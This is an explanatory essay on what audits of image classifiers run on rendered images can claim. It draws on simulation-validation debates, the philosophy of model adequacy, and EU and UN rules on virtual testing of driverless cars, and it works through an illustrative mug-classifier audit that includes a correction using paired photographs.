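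Bayes' rule shows why a positive result is more informative than a null one. Suppose that, before the test, an auditor sees a 30% chance that the model relies on the cue, and that the test falsely flags 10% of harmless cues.

| Chance that the test detects real reliance | Probability of reliance after an effect | Probability of reliance after no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 79% | 5% |
| 40% | 63% | 22% |
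| 10% | 30% | 30% |

The test in the middle row misses most real shortcuts. Finding an effect still doubles the probability, but finding none lowers it only from 30% to 22%. In the last row, the renderer doesn't contain the cue at all, so any effect the test finds is a false alarm and neither result is informative.

An auditor can find out which row applies by planting the cue in a copy of the model and running the same rendered test on it. If the test misses the planted cue, its null result for the original model is not evidence that the model ignores the cue. If the test finds the planted cue, the null result carries more weight, provided that the planted association is no stronger than one that might occur naturally. A cue present in every positive training picture is much easier to detect than one that is only slightly more common in them.

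Photographs can also support a null result. Kortylewski and colleagues trained AlexNet on rendered faces lit from one side only, and it still recognised them well when the light came from the other side. Their renderer produced no hard shadows, and those may be what makes side lighting difficult. They repeated the experiment with photographs taken under real flashes, and AlexNet again recognised faces well when they were lit from the unfamiliar side.

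## What an audit run only in simulation can claim

Kortylewski and colleagues could check their result about side lighting because they had flashes, a camera and people to photograph. Many auditors have only a renderer, and researchers disagree about what those auditors may conclude.

*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* takes the stricter view that nobody should trust a synthetic test for choosing a model until somebody has shown that it leads to the same choice as real images. The check must cover the same task, operating conditions, object categories and set of models. Zhi and colleagues had good reason for caution, since only one of their two tests kept the ranking of models. Even a test that passes supports only the choice of model, not the scores or the drone's safety. They would use synthetic images to add to real ones, not to replace them.

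Leclerc and colleagues trust simulation more. They designed 3DB to find weaknesses that should also exist in the real world, and after the studio experiment showed 85% agreement, they concluded that 3DB's results predict how models behave there. They therefore suggest following up a hypothesis about a model by either collecting photographs or running more experiments in 3DB, whereas Zhi and colleagues would accept only photographs.

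Taken literally, the strict view leaves little use for simulation, because an auditor with enough real images of the right task to validate the synthetic test could use those images to choose the model. It also can't be followed exactly, since no two audits are identical and everyone relies partly on checks made in slightly different conditions. The trusting view rests on a single narrow experiment.

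### Open systems and fitness for a purpose

Earth scientists had a similar dispute about computer models of groundwater. Governments wanted to use some of these models to judge the safety of nuclear waste sites. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify such a model, in the sense of establishing that it is true. Verification is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where the premises contain everything relevant. A groundwater model is open because it depends on properties of rock that nobody has measured everywhere.

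Like other models, a renderer relies on assumptions, including those about the mesh, the materials, the light and the camera. When a prediction based on renders fails on photographs, we may be unable to tell which assumption was wrong, and even a correct prediction may result from two wrong assumptions that cancelled each other. In 3DB, errors cancelled in this way, leaving average accuracy on renders close to the average on photographs.

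Oreskes and colleagues are also wary of models adjusted to match past data. They cite a review of five cases in which researchers later compared a model's forecasts with what happened, and none of the forecasts was accurate. They still think a match with observations supports a model to some degree, and more so when the observations are varied. They also consider models useful for exploring "what if" questions that show where more data would help most. On this account, a rendered stress test is a good way to decide what to photograph.

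Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, objects even to the idea that a match confirms a model. Modellers usually know from the start that parts of their model are false, and if a good match raises confidence in the whole model, people will trust other outputs for which the match is no evidence. Parker proposes judging whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. It is adequate in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes who the users are, what method they follow and what circumstances they work in.

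A renderer can be adequate for finding out whether top views lower a model's accuracy but useless for finding out how accurate the model is from above. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists also judged models by purpose, giving some less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

Parker also distinguishes direct tests, which sample the intended type of use, from indirect tests, which examine a model's performance in other uses. Zhi and colleagues demand a direct test. The 3DB studio experiment is an indirect test for any other audit, so its value depends on how similar that audit is. It is fair evidence about pose failures of a similar classifier on matte household objects, weaker evidence about metal ones, and no evidence about coffee in mugs. If nobody can tell whether a model is adequate for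 its purpose, Parker recommends looking for an easier purpose that is still useful, such as showing what could happen rather than what will.

This approach requires knowing how a simulation was made. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that the approach can break down when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. An auditor who buys meshes online is in that position. Zhi and colleagues were also in that position in their test on people and vehicles, because the images came from an internal generator and they had no details of how the images were made.

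### Virtual tests of driverless cars

European regulators already judge simulators by purpose. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes, contains the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It defines validation as determining how accurately a simulation represents the real world for its intended uses. A manufacturer that relies on virtual tests must, among other things,

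- state what the tests are for, and list the scenarios used to validate the simulator and their limits;
- justify how much simulated results may differ from real ones, given that aim;
- put a number on the uncertainty that comes from its modelling assumptions, for instance by comparing different modelling approaches where possible;
- add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty in the results.

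The approval authority may also run physical tests.

An auditor of vision models could adopt most of this list, using a second renderer as the different modelling approach, but the rules have two weaknesses. They set no figure for how far simulated results may differ from real ones, so the manufacturer proposes one. They also require enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way outside them, which Oreskes and colleagues would say no set of scenarios can ensure. Yearly reports partly make up for this, because the manufacturer must show that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before it went on sale.

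The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for automated valet parking in March 2026 but left the part on simulation unchanged. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries use. Its *ADS* (2024) is a proposal to turn its guidelines on the credibility of virtual testing into provisions for new UN rules. During the drafting of those rules, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026) proposed explaining that virtual tests that confirm a manufacturer's evidence should stay within the simulator's scope and capability.

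UNECE adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to test credibly, provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor vehicles in service (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026).

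Some virtual tests of cars don't test vision. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, lets manufacturers assume perfect perception in some of its simulations. Such a test can show whether a car will brake in time when it is given the correct position of everything around it, but it gives no evidence about whether renders can substitute for photographs.

### Wording for each kind of conclusion

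The table applies the idea of fitness for purpose to rendered tests. The second column gives the most an auditor can claim, and an auditor whose results fail the checks in the third column should claim less.

| Conclusion | Strongest wording from simulation alone | Checks inside simulation | Real evidence for stronger wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy level | "The model was right on 62% of these renders of mugs from above." | Good accuracy in easy views; separate figures for each mesh and renderer | A random sample of real scenes from the intended use |
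| Better model | "A will probably beat B on photographs of such scenes." | A lead larger than the variation between renderers and between meshes; similar training data for both models | Both models tested on the same photographs |
| Harm from a factor | "Top views will probably lower accuracy on photographs." | The same sign in both renderers and for most meshes; good accuracy in the easy view | The same objects photographed from both heights |
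| More harmful factor | "Top views cost more than dim light on these renders, and may do so on photographs." | A difference between the two effects larger than the variation between renderers | Real changes of camera and lamp, as large as the rendered ones |
| Model that suffers more | "A lost more than B on these renders." | The same order in points and in share of accuracy kept | Both models tested on photographs of both views |
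| Worst poses | "Failures will probably be more common in this region of poses than outside it." | Fresh renders with new meshes, made after fixing the region's borders | Photographs of random poses inside and outside the region |
| One image | "The model may fail on a scene like this." | The same failure in a second renderer and after small changes of pose | The scene rebuilt with the real object |
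| Hidden cue | "Changing the liquid changes the model's answers on renders." | A control change of similar visual size; a planted cue that the test detects | A real mug with and without coffee, and a count of coffee in the training photographs |

"Probably" appears only where earlier comparisons mostly found the same result on real images. The row on which model suffers more omits it because few people have checked such differences on real images. The claim about the cue is worded most weakly because all four premises must hold to conclude that a model relies on the cue in photographs.

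A second renderer is fairly easy to add. 3DB, by Leclerc and colleagues, uses Blender by default but lets users replace it, for example with Mitsuba, a research renderer that simulates light very accurately. Comparing results from two renderers can catch mistakes. In *Virtual KITTI 2*, some effects on distance estimates had opposite signs in the two engines, so an auditor with both would have known not to report even the direction of those effects.

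An audit needs an explicit minimum accuracy in easy views for each object it includes. Leclerc and colleagues wanted their meshes to be classified at a reasonable rate in simple poses, yet they kept a mug that scored 13.4%. A threshold of 50% would have excluded it, along with the bowl, the pitcher and the teapot. An auditor should still list the excluded objects, because a low score may come from a weakness in the model rather than a bad mesh.

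### A fault common to every renderer

Agreement between renderers shows only that they don't differ much. Let P be the true effect of a factor on photographs, c the error common to all the renderers, and e₁ and e₂ the errors specific to each of two. Their results are

R₁ = P + c + e₁ and R₂ = P + c + e₂.

If two renderers estimate the loss on photographs, P, as P + c + e₁ and P + c + e₂, the difference between their estimates is e₁ − e₂. The common error c cancels, so comparing the two estimates cannot reveal it. Suppose that three renderers put the loss from top views at 26, 27 and 28 points, and that the loss on photographs is 7. The estimates agree to within 2 points, but all are about 20 points too high. Adding more such renderers would bring the average closer to P + c, not to P.

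Different renderers are likely to produce the same errors because they usually share inputs, including any flaws in the mesh. Using several meshes helps, but meshes from one scanner can share its faults. The auditor also designs every scene and may leave hands, dirt and steam out of all of them.

Varying the whole method of making images is better than varying only the rendering program, because methods with unrelated faults are less likely to produce the same wrong result. An auditor could compare a scanned mug with one that an artist modelled by hand, or use a generative model to edit a photograph. However, all these methods test the same classifier, and a classifier trained only on photographs may respond to every kind of artificial image in the same wrong way.

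### One audit, three statements

Suppose a company wants to mount a camera above a kitchen counter and asks an auditor whether its classifier will work there. In this example, whose figures are invented, the auditor renders two mugs from every direction and finds that accuracy is lowest within 20 degrees of straight overhead, where it is 35 points lower than near table height.

The 35 points are probably too high because the auditor chose this region after seeing the results. The auditor therefore fixes the region's borders, scans eight other mugs and renders 2,000 new scenes for each view in two programs.

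| Renderer | Near table height | Near overhead | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 89% | 62% | 27 points |
| Second | 85% | 64% | 21 points |

Accuracy near table height is good in both programs. The average drop is 24 points, four times the difference between the programs. Averaged over the two programs, the drops for the eight mugs are 8, 12, 16, 22, 26, 30, 36 and 42 points. If these mugs were a random sample of mugs, the 95% interval for the average drop would run from 14 to 34 points, but it would cover only the variation between mugs and not the rendering gap.

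Suppose an auditor measures 62% accuracy on one set of rendered mugs seen from above, and never changes the handle separately from the view. The report would overclaim if it said, "The model is 62% accurate on mugs seen from above because it depends on seeing the handle." Accuracy could differ on other images, and something else about the view could be causing the errors.

The statement "Simulated results may not reflect real performance, and the model may behave differently from some viewpoints" is empty because it is true of every model. No photograph could prove it wrong, and it doesn't help a company decide where to put a camera.

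A defensible version of the claim is longer: "On renders of eight mugs in kitchen scenes, the model was less accurate when the camera was within 20 degrees of overhead than when it was near table height. Accuracy fell by an average of 27 points with one renderer and 21 with the other, and it fell for all eight mugs. It will probably fall on photographs of similar mugs too, but nobody has measured by how much. The company should photograph mugs from both heights before installing an overhead camera."

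The evidence favours keeping the sentence about photographs, though somebody who shares Zhi and colleagues' view would delete it and accept the rest. The studio experiment tested the same kind of failure on similar objects, and two sets of photographs could refute the prediction. The sentence also shows the company what is missing. In their survey of AI-written programs for robots and other equipment, Li and colleagues list the link between simulation and reality as one of five things that reports rarely include.

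### What sixty photographs add

With a few real trials, the auditor can make a claim about accuracy itself. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, a method for robots whose arithmetic also works for images. The auditor simulates many scenes, repeats a random sample of them in reality, and uses the average difference between the paired results to correct the simulated average.

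Let M be the number of simulated scenes and n the number that the tester also tries in reality. Let f be the simulated result for a scene and Y the real one, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

estimate = (1/M) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f),

where the first sum covers all M scenes and the second only the n pairs.

In the mug audit, the first renderer gave 62% on 2,000 overhead scenes. Suppose the auditor rebuilds 60 of them with the real mugs and gets these results.

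| | Right on the photograph | Wrong on the photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right on the render | 36 | 2 |
| Wrong on the render | 7 | 15 |

On the 60 scenes that have both a photograph and a render, the classifier is right on 43 photographs and 38 renders, so its accuracy on renders is 8.3 points too low. Adding this to its 62% accuracy on all 2,000 renders gives a corrected estimate of 70.3%. The photographs alone give 71.7%, which is higher because the 60 scenes were slightly easier than average, with 63.3% accuracy on their renders against 62% overall.

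The correction also lowers the estimate's standard error to about 4.9 points, from 5.8 with the photographs alone. Reaching that precision with photographs alone would take about 84 scenes. The auditor can now report that the model is about 70% accurate on these eight mugs from above in such kitchens, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 80%. These figures use a bell-curve approximation, whereas Badithela and colleagues use intervals that remain valid for small samples.

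The method doesn't require a good simulator to be valid, because the pairs measure whatever error it makes. The simulator's quality determines only how much the simulated results help. They reduce the uncertainty if Y − f varies less than Y does, which works out as

ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y),

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results and the σs are their standard deviations. When the two vary equally, the correlation must exceed 0.5. In the mug example it is 0.67 and the threshold is 0.53. If it were zero, the correction would raise the standard error from 5.8 to 8.4 points, and the auditor would do better to ignore the renders.

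Badithela and colleagues found this pattern with a real robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They tested one policy trained only to move a tomato and another trained on seven objects, using 60 pairs for each policy.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Seven-object policy, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
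| Seven-object policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows use the same policy, robot and simulator. The simulated results separated the hard starting position from the easy ones, but they didn't predict the smaller differences that remained once the hard position was excluded. So a correlation measured on a mixture of easy and hard scenes may not hold for the easy scenes alone.

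More simulation can't make up for a weak correlation between simulated and real results. When the researchers sampled up to 50,000 extra simulated trials for the seven-object policy with four positions, the benefit levelled off within 5,000, because the uncertainty about the average error depends on the number of paired real and simulated trials. They improved the pairing by using the same random seed in both trials and averaging the simulated results over 20 slightly shifted starting positions for each real one. An auditor could similarly render each photographed mug at several nearby angles and average the results.

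The guarantee also requires the simulated scenes and the real trials to represent the same range of situations. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because their extra simulated objects came from an online collection rather than the set of real objects. They removed kinds of object that had no real counterpart, but the two sets may still have differed. The mug auditor avoids this problem by scanning the real mugs first, though the result covers only those eight mugs.
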